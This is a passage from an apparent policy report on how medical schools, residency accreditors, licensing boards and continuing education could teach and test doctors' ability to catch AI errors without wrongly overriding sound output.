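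A programme could probably satisfy both 4.3 and 4.9 with modest effort. For 4.3, it might hold a session on patient privacy and on telling patients when AI is involved, and add a line about responsible use of technology to the form faculty use to rate residents. For 4.9, it might teach residents to use the hospital's AI scribe and have a supervisor rate how well they work with it. Residents could get good ratings on both even if no one had ever shown them a wrong AI output.

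On a strict reading, the programme could leave AI out altogether, because "e.g." only introduces an example, and secure messaging and video consultations would also count as technology. Reviewers might object if the hospital used AI on every ward, but they would have little in the text to cite.

The placement of the two examples is a bigger weakness than their brevity. Overseeing AI is mostly patient care, since the resident has to decide whether an AI system's diagnosis or dose is right for a particular patient, but the proposed requirements on patient care and medical knowledge do not mention AI. Neither does the one on learning from practice, although it covers appraising scientific evidence, which a keen programme director could interpret to include AI's answers. The revision would also require programmes to give residents ready access to "decision support materials", which might well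 include AI, but would not require anyone to check that residents can tell when those materials are wrong.

The proposal also shifts the obligation from the resident to the programme. Under the current requirements, residents "must demonstrate" a commitment to professionalism. Under the new wording, the programme must provide instruction and assessment. A programme would meet 4.3 even if it taught the subject, assessed a resident and found the resident poor at it. The twice-yearly reviews or the programme director's final attestation might still stop that resident, but they will catch poor AI oversight only if someone has looked for it.

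The current text breaks most competencies into smaller ones, such as identifying system errors or recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The ACGME would move these from the requirements to a separate guidance document, which programmes are to consider when they assess residents. None of the items listed for professionalism, learning from practice, communication or systems-based practice mentions AI. Each specialty's review committee, which oversees its programmes, is to define the items for patient care and medical knowledge.

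Those committees' existing specialty-specific competency requirements would also move to guidance. The radiology committee, for example, could recommend that residents learn to catch missed cancers but would find it harder to make this a binding competency. But the proposal appears to let committees keep specifying the teaching and clinical experiences that residents must have. A committee could therefore require practice with AI errors, though this would guarantee only that residents took part.

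The ACGME (2026) posted the proposal on 8 September and took comments until 23 October. The text has apparently not changed since. In early December, UA.News' *US proposes dropping requirement to train residents to detect substance use disorders*, a summary of a STAT News report, still described it as a proposal that could take effect in July 2028.

| | MD schools | Residencies |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Final, in force from July 2027 | Proposed for July 2028 |
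| Where AI appears | Diagnosis and patient management | Professionalism and use of health system resources |
| Must the programme teach AI? | Yes | It must teach about technology, with AI as an example |
| Evidence required | Up to three learning objectives and how the school assesses them | Instruction in, and assessment of, the wider competency |
| Required error detection rate or wrongful override rate | None | None |

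A student who enters medical school in August 2027 and takes the usual four years will graduate in 2031. The first doctors to train from start to finish under both sets of rules would therefore complete the shortest residencies in 2034 and the longest in 2038.

### The licensing examination

The USMLE, which students take during medical school and residency, does not appear to test AI oversight, and a candidate can pass without judging an AI system's output. It does test some skills that are useful for oversight. A candidate who can work out how likely a positive test result is to be correct can do the same for a positive result from an AI retinal screening system. The exam also makes candidates reason without AI, which offers some protection against never-skilling.

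The licensing examination does not test what schools teach about AI, which weakens accreditation as well. The LCME asks schools for charts comparing their students' results on Step 1 and the clinical knowledge part of Step 2 with national results. For most of medicine, those charts are an outside check on what a school reports about its own teaching. AI teaching gets no such check, and students busy preparing for the examination have little reason to spend time on it. The volunteers who revise the questions each year could add cases with a flawed AI suggestion much sooner than either accreditor could rewrite its standards.

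### Short standards and detailed ones

The accreditors have reasons for keeping their wording short. The LCME's *Call for Public Comment on Proposed Changes* (2026) describes the wider rewrite as an effort to clarify, streamline and make expectations more transparent. The ACGME's revision would cut its common requirements by 43%, according to UA.News. Every requirement creates paperwork for each programme, which takes up time its director could spend teaching residents.

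Short wording also stays current longer. The ACGME revises these requirements about once a decade, so the new text may have to last until the late 2030s. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have required residents to learn to write prompts, a skill that already matters less. The common requirements also have to suit psychiatrists, surgeons and radiologists, who use different tools that fail in different ways. Accreditors also lack good evidence on which training works. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of AI instruction and wrong advice still misled many of them, so an accreditor that had required such a course would have little benefit to show.

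Critics of general wording worry that schools neglect whatever an accreditor stops naming. For example, HealthDay (2026) reports that the LCME removed language on health inequities from its new standards, and that experts think some schools may now give the subject less priority. The loss is smaller than that account suggests, because the final standards still require teaching on "factors that contribute to disparate health outcomes". But the experts' reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI oversight, which most schools have never taught in depth and would have to take time from established subjects to teach.

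The accreditors can also set specific requirements. The LCME requires at least 130 weeks of instruction. The ACGME (2026) drafted nutrition requirements that define particular experiences and competencies, and asked each specialty's committee to consider adopting them. It could do the same for AI. But specific requirements can also be dropped, as the ACGME now proposes for its rule on training in pain management and substance use disorders, which took effect only in 2019.

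Much of this disagreement is about length, and a standard on oversight can be short. The ACGME could replace its two examples with one sentence under patient care, requiring residents to show that they can correct errors in the AI output used in their specialty without rejecting sound output. This sentence should stay current about as long as the proposed wording because it names no product or technique. A lecture on ethics would not satisfy it, but programmes whose hospitals use little AI could meet it with simulated cases. Until educators agreed on a common test, however, each programme would have to set its own pass mark, and a resident who passed in one hospital might fail in another.

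## How oversight can be taught and tested

Educators have proposed several ways to teach and test AI oversight. Most adapt something hospitals and medical schools already do, such as a supervisor's questions on the ward or a practical examination with actors. They should therefore be fairly easy to introduce, although deciding who has passed is harder.

### A supervisor's questions

The best-known method gives supervisors a sequence of questions for trainees who have used AI. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, call it DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. (Abdulnour is the doctor who kept the ventilated patient on broad antibiotics.) Hunton and colleagues imagine a resident who consults AI about a young patient with several weeks of fever, a rash and pain that moves from joint to joint.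 With that resident, the conversation might go as follows:

1. Diagnosis. The resident explains aloud how they summarised the problem and which diseases they considered. The supervisor then asks which tool they used, what they typed, how they followed up, and whether the AI's answer added to their own list or replaced it.
2. Evidence. The supervisor asks which findings support the leading diagnosis, which count against it, and how the resident verified the AI's answer. The supervisor may also have the resident present a case without AI, to see whether they depend on it.
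3. Feedback. The resident says what they missed, both in the medicine and in their use of the AI, and the supervisor responds to that self-assessment.
4. Teaching. The supervisor fills the gap, which might be the causes of migrating joint pain or the habit of asking leading questions.

For the last step, Abdulnour and colleagues also propose teaching trainees two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" works with the AI throughout and refines its output. They recommend the centaur approach for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg approach for well-defined, low-risk ones.

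The method has spread quickly. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* introduces it to teachers in San Francisco, and a handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI, 2026) recommends it for doctors training in that field. The University of British Columbia's rules for students (UBC, 2026) turn it into a self-check, in which students list their own diagnoses before using AI and later consider whether they could defend the conclusion aloud to a supervisor.

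DEFT-AI lets the supervisor hear how a trainee thinks, which few tests do. But the supervisor will only notice AI errors they recognise themselves. Hunton and colleagues point out that supervisors may lack confidence in unfamiliar cases and trainees may know the tools better. The conversation produces no score, and it never starts if the trainee doesn't mention using AI.

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes a similar four-stage conversation for cases in which the trainee and the AI disagree. These cases are good for teaching because the supervisor and trainee can examine the reasons on both sides. But a supervisor who waits for disagreements will miss trainees who have accepted a wrong answer from the AI.

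### Checking one claim at a time

Trainees told to "check the answer" may not know where to start. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, have them split an answer into claims, because one paragraph can contain a correct definition, an outdated recommendation and an invented reference. In their example about a fictional drug, an AI system writes that a 2026 guideline recommends Drug X as first-line treatment for all adults with Condition Q, that the drug is safe in kidney disease without a dose change, and that this patient should start it today.

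The student lists the claims and decides what evidence each one needs. The guideline's text can show whether it recommends Drug X and for whom. A drug reference can confirm the dose for a patient with reduced kidney function, but neither source can show whether this patient should take the drug or wants to. The student then decides how thoroughly to check each claim, based on the harm a mistake could do, and inspects the evidence. The student records whether to use each claim only for background study, revise it, reject it or refer it to someone more expert.

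The teacher gets a written decision on every claim and can compare it with an answer key. The comparison shows whether the student rejected sound claims or accepted false ones. The method is too slow for a doctor with a full clinic to use on every sentence, so it probably works best as practice in deciding which two or three to check.

Teachers can write an answer key only if every student sees the same output. *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine* describes an exercise in which new medical students critique ten fixed ChatGPT answers during their first month. If the students had written their own prompts, the teachers would have faced more than 150 different outputs. The students get less practice in prompting, but their teachers can anticipate the critiques and give each student feedback on the references they cite.

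### Planted errors and practical examinations

*From authoring to editing* applies the same idea to AI scribes. A trainee interviews a simulated patient while a scribe listens, then corrects a draft note in which the teacher has planted errors. Beginners look for one obvious kind of error, and later notes mix subtler kinds. For each type of error, the teacher scores the share found and whether each correction was right. With only a total score, a trainee who spots wrong facts could still get a respectable result while missing every omission, the most common type of error in AI-written notes.

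A more advanced exercise uses a note in which every fact is correct but the emphasis is wrong. For example, the draft might describe a sore knee at length and mention chest pain only in the last line. The trainee reorganises the note and explains the changes in writing, and a teacher grades the explanation. In the framework, students don't do this exercise until they work on the wards, because they need to know some medicine to judge what matters in a note.

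These exercises would fit into the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between timed stations and examiners mark them against a checklist. A candidate might spend eight minutes with an actor and six correcting the AI's draft. The examiner could plant three errors in the draft, such as a missing allergy, a wrong dose and an invented family history. The actor could mention three unusual details that the draft records correctly, such as a childhood illness rarely seen today. Candidates who deleted those details would lose marks for wrongly overriding the AI, which the framework's own error exercise does not score.

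Other stations can have the AI switched off. Quinn recommends that dental students interpret X-rays and plan treatment at such stations, and that they also take oral examinations in which they explain their reasoning. A school that tested students only on checking AI drafts would not find out whether they could write a note themselves.

### Answering before the AI does

In another exercise, the trainee records an answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. The teacher can tell whether the trainee was right and whether seeing the AI's answer made the trainee's better or worse.

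*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used this design for reading X-rays. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by about the same amount, 13.0 points, when the AI was right, but fell twice as much, by 9.6 points, when it was wrong. Their final scores alone would not have shown this difference.

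*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) separates the two effects in the same way. Its 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% with a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When the physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, against 34% without such a citation) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35%, against 92%). The citations may not explain all of this difference, since physicians who already found an answer convincing were probably readier to see support for it in the sources.

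When used as a test, the method may overstate how well doctors oversee AI if they see the AI's answer first at work, because writing down their own answer beforehand may make them more willing to defend it.

### Practice with and without AI

Burk-Rafel and Wachter, who coined the term "supervisory reasoning", want trainees to practise continually both with and without AI. According to the Greek news site topontiki.gr, they also propose simulated cases with embedded errors, and assessments that separate the trainee's contribution from the algorithm's.

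A combined score is not enough to separate a clinician's contribution from the AI's. Suppose that an AI system answers 85% of a set of cases correctly, and two residents each score 85% when they use it. Alone, one scores 75% and the other 50%. Either may have simply copied the AI's answers. To find out, the examiner has to look at the cases the AI got wrong. A resident who corrected a third of those but changed a few of the AI's right answers to wrong ones contributed something, even though the total stayed the same.

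*From authoring to editing* recommends spreading "AI-off" exercises across training instead of putting them in one block. Teachers grade each unaided note with the same checklist and track the results over time to see whether a trainee is losing the skill. Nobody has established how often trainees need this practice.

### Earning access to AI

Schools could also withhold AI for a task until the trainee can do the task without it. Quinn, drawing on the article by Ke and colleagues, proposes that students first reach set milestones unaided, then use AI with guidance, and later work with it under supervision. This sequence fits well with entrustable professional activities, which already base the level of supervision on the competence a trainee has demonstrated.

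A resident might write discharge summaries unaided until two supervisors agreed that the summaries were consistently sound. The resident could then use an AI scribe while a supervisor compared every summary with the patient's record. After the resident passed a test with planted errors, the supervisor would check only a sample.

UBC's rules instead depend mostly on a student's year of study. Students may not use AI scribes independently in their first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. Rules based on year are easier to administer, but students who still write poor notes reach the fourth year with everyone else, and only the person who gives approval can hold them back.

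Making residents earn access to AI scribes also delays a large time saving. *From authoring to editing* cites a study of five academic health centres in which residents who used AI scribes saved 94 minutes in the record system for every eight scheduled hours, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all users. Programmes will be reluctant to withhold that benefit for long, and they have no agreed standard for when a trainee writes well enough without AI. They can control access to the hospital's scribe, but trainees can still open a chatbot on their phones.

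### What studies of training have measured

Researchers could test these teaching methods by training some clinicians and not others, then comparing how many AI errors each group catches and how many correct outputs it rejects. Most evaluations have instead used easier measures.

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents. They prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared the answers in small groups and learned a structured way to appraise them. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* reports on 139 fifth-year students who took a course on clinical reasoning with AI. The table sets these beside the two randomised trials from Pakistan:

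| Study | What it compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Black Box* | 53 residents before the workshop, 44 after | Confidence in appraising AI output | 60.4% before, 79.5% after |
| *Integrating Generative AI* | The same 139 students before and after the course | Self-rated AI literacy | 3.57 before, 4.23 after (effect size 0.98) |
| *Automation Bias* trial | Sound or flawed advice, for 44 trained physicians | Diagnostic reasoning with planted errors | 14 points lower with flawed advice |
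| *Behavioral Nudges* trial | With or without accuracy ratings, for 72 trained physicians | Diagnostic reasoning with planted errors | 7.6 points higher with ratings |

None of the four studies compares trained with untrained clinicians. Every physician in the Pakistani trials had taken AI training, and the other two studies relied on self-reports. The workshop's surveys were anonymous and unpaired, so some of the rise in confidence could have come from less confident residents skipping the second survey.

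Confidence is a poor measure of whether trainees catch errors, since the students in Teng's trial who were misled by wrong explanations also became more confident. The workshop also raised the share of residents concerned about inaccurate AI predictions from 69.8% to 88.6%. A resident who acts on that concern may catch more errors, wrongly reject more good answers, or both.

Wider reviews describe similar gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Medical Education Continuum* (2026) found that much of the evidence on AI in medical education concerns usability, satisfaction, confidence or short-term performance, and little concerns lasting learning or changes in practice. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found no validated test of people's ability to judge AI outputs. The usual questionnaire on digital health skills dates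 from 2006 and measures people's perception of their own competence, which they consistently overestimate. *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) lists as an open question whether training improves error detection in AI-written notes.

A trial with about 35 clinicians in each group could be large enough to be useful. If untrained clinicians catch half of the planted errors on average, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 65%. This assumes that each clinician sees ten errors and that individuals' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The second Pakistani trial was roughly this size. Researchers would need to include many more sound outputs to tell whether training had also made clinicians too suspicious.

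### How many errors a test needs

Any test of oversight has to score both the error detection rate and the wrongful override rate, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A single accuracy score can hide whether someone accepts or rejects too much. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of which were wrong. If each judgement were simply marked right or wrong, a student who accepted all ten answers and one who rejected all ten would both score 50%.

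Colson and Ballard cite a study in which final-year students judged a median of 56% of AI answers correctly when they also had to justify their verdicts. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show whether the students were too trusting or too suspicious, which would require opposite remedies.

Even with separate scores, a short test provides little information about an individual. The next table shows how uncertain the detection rate is for candidates who catch 80% of the planted errors. The last column gives the number of real outputs they would have to review to encounter as many errors as the test contains if the AI were wrong 2% of the time.

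| Errors caught | True detection rate (95% interval) | Real outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 500 |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 1,000 |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | 2,500 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 5,000 |

If the pass mark were 16 out of 20, a candidate who catches 85% of errors on average would fail about one time in six by chance.

An error rate of 2% is realistic for a good system. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. At that rate, a pathologist would have to complete nearly 900 readings to encounter 20 errors, and someone would have to establish the right answer for each reading. Examiners therefore have to plant errors if they want a result within a reasonable time.

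The wrongful override rate is even harder to measure when the AI is accurate. With a 98% accurate system, a reviewer who wrongly overrides more than about 2% of sound outputs does net harm. For the 95% interval to lie below 2%, a candidate would have to review 183 sound outputs without wrongly changing any. At two minutes each, that would take about six hours.

Short tests could show whether a course works long before schools could fairly use them to decide which students should fail. If fifty students each see ten planted errors, the 500 results are enough to estimate the class average fairly well, although the estimate may depend on which ten errors the teacher chose. To assess individuals, a programme could combine many small tests. At five planted errors a month, a trainee would reach 100 in 20 months, but their skill may have changed by then.

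### Whether people behave the same way at work

Examination candidates know that some of the outputs are probably wrong, so they may read more carefully than they do at work and change more correct outputs. A trial registration on Veeva lists fatigue on long shifts and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance, and a six-minute station reproduces neither. Hunton and colleagues note that decades of research have found people unreliable at supervising automated systems for long periods. An examiner could make the test more like work by lengthening it and lowering the error rate, but would then need far more outputs to get the same number of errors.

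Clinicians who expect errors can still miss them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Failing an oversight test may therefore be more informative than passing it. A clinician who misses a tenfold dosing error while looking for mistakes will probably miss it on a night shift too, but one who finds it might not look as hard on the ward.

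Hospitals could measure clinicians' ordinary behaviour more accurately by planting errors in their real work. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then notifies the screener that they were fake. A radiology department could add old scans with wrong AI marks to a reading list and withdraw them as soon as the radiologist had reported them. Planting a wrong dose in a live prescription would be much more dangerous, because a nurse might give it before anyone removed it. Staff would also have to know that the hospital planted errors, although knowing this might help keep them alert.

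### Whether a pass carries over to another tool

AI tools fail in different ways. An AI scribe may leave out an allergy, a sepsis predictor may fail to alert, and a chatbot may cite a real article that does not support its claim. A doctor's skill at checking a discharge summary against the chart is weak evidence that they can find a tumour the software did not mark.

Small differences between tools may matter too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians were far less likely to resist wrong answers that they thought a citation supported. Physicians who passed a test on a chatbot without references might therefore do much worse with one that supplied them. Colson and Ballard argue that their method works across many AI systems because it assesses the person's checking rather than the model. That is plausible for written answers, but the method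 offers little help with a scan. Evidence from one kind of image may also not apply to another. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that its findings on automation bias come from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and that no comparable experiment has tested sonographers during live scanning.

A passing test result can also go out of date, even if the doctor keeps using the same product. *From authoring to editing* predicts that as models improve, teachers will have to worry less about excessive trust and more about reflexive distrust. Doctors who learned to correct an old model's frequent mistakes might keep changing the output of a new one that no longer makes them.

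One remedy is to combine a general test during training with a short set of cases for each tool. *Do as AI say*, an early experiment on how physicians respond to advice, suggested having clinicians practise on a library of selected cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses before using it. The developer or the hospital would have to collect real cases that the system had got wrong, and new ones after each major update.

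## Licensing, board certification and continuing education

A doctor who finished residency in 2012 may practise until the 2040s but will never take the tests that medical schools and residencies might introduce. State boards renew that doctor's licence, specialty boards maintain the certification, and both count continuing medical education (CME) towards their requirements. Both kinds of board could teach practising doctors to oversee AI sooner than a new curriculum could, but so far they have mostly offered advice and optional courses.

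### What the Federation told licensing boards

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which the state boards belong to, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. Because the boards can regulate doctors but not tools, the guidance makes the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. It says boards should apply more scrutiny as the AI comes closer to practising medicine. According to JD Supra, the FSMB rates administrative tasks as low risk and clinical decision support as high risk.

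The guidance is most demanding about how doctors respond to AI recommendations. Doctors who follow a recommendation should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. If they depart from it, they should record their reasons and be ready to defend them. A board that enforced this could discipline a doctor either for missing an AI error or for wrongly overriding a correct output.

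Some of these expectations are hard to meet. Even when an algorithm is too complex to explain, the FSMB expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. A doctor given a sepsis score without reasons could only guess, but could more realistically explain why acting on the score, or ignoring it, was right for that patient. The amount of documentation is also a problem, because the FSMB wants the record to show how the doctor used any result the AI produced. A doctor who asked OpenEvidence questions at the average user's rate would have to write up to 474 entries a year, although some questions do not concern a particular patient.

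The FSMB's guidance says doctors should regularly take accredited courses on AI's uses and risks. CLEAR's *FSMB recommendations on use of AI in clinical care* quotes a summary that says the policy "recommends requiring" such courses, but the FSMB's own wording is weaker and leaves it to doctors to seek them out. The FSMB also wants hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools to teach doctors about them and share reports on how the tools perform.

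Licensing boards mostly investigate complaints, so a doctor who misses half of an AI system's errors will not come to a board's attention unless a patient suffers harm and somebody traces it to the doctor's decision. Poor records are probably more likely to draw a board's attention. According to the FSMB, inadequate records were the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, and a doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft without correcting it is responsible for its contents.

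Boards have been slow to act on the guidance. In a talk giving his personal views, FSMB lawyer Brad Sherman described a review of the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards (Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*). Only 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and most of those had not moved beyond awareness. Some of the activity has little to do with doctors' skills. North Dakota's board, for example, bought an AI tool for its own investigations.

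The FSMB has since set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, which will not bind the boards. The workgroup's task includes practitioners' qualifications and oversight responsibilities, according to the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026). But it will focus on AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor, so it may have less to say about doctors who routinely check AI drafts. The group met in early October, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), and will invite comments on a draft before the FSMB adopts anything. According to Sherman, it will report to the FSMB's delegates in April 2027.

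On 12 November 2026 the FSMB and the AMA released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI. The proceedings set priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce (*AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, 2026). It makes sense to address the three together, because it is unfair to hold doctors responsible for a task they have not been trained to do.

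The two organisations have different positions on liability, however. Three days earlier, the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, had voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors, and not doctors, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. (Its October framework for agentic AI, as Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises it, assigns accountability partly by who could have prevented the harm.)

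The AMA's policy and the FSMB's guidance can coexist in principle, because courts decide who pays for an injury and boards decide whether a doctor should keep a licence. But a law that protected doctors only when they rejected AI advice would encourage them to reject more of it, which could do harm if the system was very accurate. The FSMB expects doctors to have a reason whether they accept or reject the advice, so its guidance doesn't create this incentive.

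### AI and licence renewal

No state appears to require doctors to study AI to renew their licences, though most require continuing medical education. Mississippi requires 40 hours every two years and California requires 50. Wyoming requires 60 every three years, according to FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education Requirements* (2026).

States often reserve some of those hours for a subject that legislators or boards consider urgent. Wisconsin requires doctors to spend two of their 30 hours on its opioid prescribing guidelines. California requires doctors to take a one-time 12 hours on pain management and care of the dying by their second renewal or within four years, whichever comes first. FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education by State* notes that pathologists and radiologists are exempt, and that other doctors can instead take 12 hours on treating patients dependent on opioids.

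A state could write an AI rule in the same form. It would reach nearly every doctor within a few years, including those who graduated decades ago, and the state could vary it by specialty. California left radiologists out of its pain rule because they rarely manage pain, but an AI rule might well start with them. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1153* (2024), which made CME a condition of license renewal, would also suit an AI rule, since it says doctors need CME partly "to prepare for the patients and health issues of the future".

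Every mandated hour takes time a doctor could spend on something else. Two hours on AI would be only 4% of the hours California requires, but a psychiatrist who uses no AI might learn more from two hours on new drugs. Legislators also find it easier to add subjects than to remove them, and a course written for the chatbots of 2024 would already need rewriting.

### What specialty boards test

Specialty boards have a better tool than the states because they assess doctors rather than only counting hours of continuing education. They also reach doctors throughout their careers, though not all of them. Internists certified before 1990, for instance, hold certificates that never expire.

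One would expect certification to change first in radiology, since most AI-enabled medical devices are for radiologists. The American Board of Radiology already examines noninterpretive skills, such as patient safety and imaging informatics, and questions about AI fit naturally there. But neither it nor any other specialty board appears to grade physicians on catching software's errors.

Since 2013, doctors from many fields have been able to earn a specialist certificate in clinical informatics. It covers selecting and managing health information systems, so it suits the few doctors who run a hospital's AI, but an ordinary internist who reads AI-drafted notes has no reason to earn it.

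Sherman describes a further difficulty for examiners. In January 2026 OpenEvidence reported a perfect score on questions in the style of the national licensing examination, and candidates now study with tools that they cannot use in the examination. Such examinations still test the unaided knowledge that oversight depends on, but they cannot test how doctors respond to a fluent but wrong answer from an AI tool.

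The American Board of Internal Medicine has for several years let doctors consult the reference tool UpToDate during its longer recertification examination, to make the examination more like clinical practice. The same reasoning supports including questions that come with an AI answer, provided that some of those answers are wrong.

Radiology's system of continuing certification would suit this especially well. Radiologists answer at least 52 short online questions a year instead of taking a single long examination. If ten of those questions each year showed an image with a wrong AI mark and another ten showed one with a correct mark, the board would see each radiologist handle 50 errors and 50 correct outputs over five years. That is still too few to score an individual precisely.

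The pooled results would be useful much earlier. If 5,000 radiologists answered the same question, far more than the 27 in Dratsch's experiment, the board would know to within about 1.4 percentage points how often that wrong mark misled them. It could then tell radiologists which kinds of error their colleagues miss, and compare those who trained before AI with those who trained alongside it. However, radiologists would soon learn to suspect any mark in a question.

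### How doctors earn CME credit

Most boards count credits in a system that the AMA owns. One credit usually represents an hour of an approved activity. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education approves many of the organisations that award credits, including medical schools, hospitals and specialty societies. A doctor can earn a credit by attending a lecture. For a recorded course or a journal article, the doctor must also pass an assessment, but the organiser sets it and it usually covers what the doctor has just heard or read.

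Suppose two doctors attend an hour-long lecture on errors in AI-drafted notes. Both receive one continuing education credit without showing how many errors they catch, even if one answered email throughout the lecture and the other went back to the clinic and began checking every medication list.

Randomised trials have typically found that CME meetings improve practice by several percentage points, and interactive teaching tends to work better than lectures. But the Pakistani trials showed that doctors can take a course on AI and still follow wrong advice from an AI.

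Electronic tracking will not help with this, because it records the same hours as before. The Texas Medical Board's *Continuing Education Requirements for Physicians* makes tracking mandatory for all its licensees from September 2026. The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure now verifies doctors' hours through a tracking organisation or an active specialty certificate, and no longer takes documents from doctors directly. Tracking makes it harder to claim a course one never took, and it could show how many doctors choose courses on AI. Because a specialty certificate is enough in Mississippi, a specialty board that began to test AI oversight would also change what keeps a doctor licensed there.

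Performance improvement CME, another format in the credit system, suits oversight better. Doctors measure part of their own practice, change it and measure it again, and can earn 20 credits for completing all the stages. A family doctor might take 50 AI-drafted notes they have already signed and ask a colleague to compare them with recordings of the visits. If the colleague found that 12 of the 20 errors in the drafts were still in the signed notes, the doctor would know they had caught only 40%. The doctor could then check medication and allergies first for three months and repeat the count. Unlike a lecture or examination, this measures behaviour at work, but it requires a colleague's time and a clinic that keeps its recordings.

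Doctors can also earn credit for looking things up. UpToDate has long offered half a credit for researching a clinical question, on the principle that doctors learn well when they need an answer. Sherman notes that OpenEvidence, the free AI platform that reported the perfect examination score, has offered accredited education and credit towards maintaining certification since July 2026. If it gave half a credit for each question, its average user would meet California's two-year requirement in under three months of normal use.

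Continuing education credit for using an AI tool could help or harm oversight, depending on what doctors must do to earn it. Requiring them to open a cited source and explain whether it applies to the patient would reward checking. Giving credit just for reading the answer would encourage doctors to accept it unchecked. The company that makes the tool also has little reason to award credit for finding the tool's mistakes.

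### AI courses and who pays for them

Doctors have reason to want AI courses. In the AMA's survey, 88% worried about losing skills, especially those with ten years or less in practice (*AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*, 2026). In November 2025, the AMA's delegates directed it to support continuing medical education that trains the current workforce (*Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*). The AMA's own offerings include a four-module ethics series, with a toolkit for evaluating and monitoring AI and a module built on realistic clinical scenarios. The Radiological Society of North America sells a certificate course on imaging AI.

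Nobody appears to have counted how many practising doctors have completed such a course. No trial seems to have shown that a course on AI helps practising doctors, students or residents catch a larger share of errors. Doctors who choose these courses are likely to be already interested in AI, so voluntary courses may miss those who most need them.

The largest new effort is Upskill for Health, which the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS) and the American Academy of Nursing (AAN) launched in November. CMSS has more than 50 member societies, which run many of the courses that doctors take. To prepare, the two organisations reviewed AI readiness in medicine and in nursing. Both reviews found that governance had fallen behind adoption, that practice had moved ahead of education, and that being ready for AI means more than knowing how to operate a tool (CMSS and AAN, 2026). The third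 finding matters most here because courses on operating a tool are the easiest to produce.

Each coalition will work in one clinical field. Those that go on to a second phase, in which they test their designs in practice, will get larger awards. The $10 million is for at least ten coalitions, so the average is at most $1 million each. That is plenty for a coalition that decides to run a trial of whether training improves error detection.

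All the money comes from Google.org, whose parent company develops medical AI. Google.org is also paying half of a separate $10 million programme, with the Johnson & Johnson Foundation, to teach AI literacy to rural health workers. Google (2026) says that programme aims to bridge a gap in AI adoption. Training for adoption differs from training for oversight, because a clinic's staff can start using AI every day and still accept its wrong answers.

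There is no evidence that Google has influenced the content of either programme, and an independent body chose to make Upskill for Health about more than tool use. The programme's requirements are a more likely problem. Coalitions apply by identifying an opportunity where AI could make a significant difference, so a coalition that suspected AI was doing harm in its field would have difficulty writing a proposal. A coalition that found its clinicians did better without AI would have little to put into practice in the second phase.

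The rules for accredited courses offer partial protection, because companies that make or sell healthcare products may pay for accredited education but may not control its content. It is less clear how these rules apply to a company whose main business is outside healthcare, or to a framework that later courses only draw on. CMSS and AAN could address much of the concern by requiring every funded coalition to publish its clinicians' error detection and wrongful override rates, whatever the results. Refusing the money would force specialty societies to charge doctors for the training or do less of it.

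### The eight-hour rule on addiction

A federal training mandate can reach practising doctors quickly. The Medication Access and Training Expansion Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, requires almost everyone who registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe controlled drugs to complete eight hours of training on treating opioid and other substance use disorders. The requirement applies to dentists, nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as doctors.

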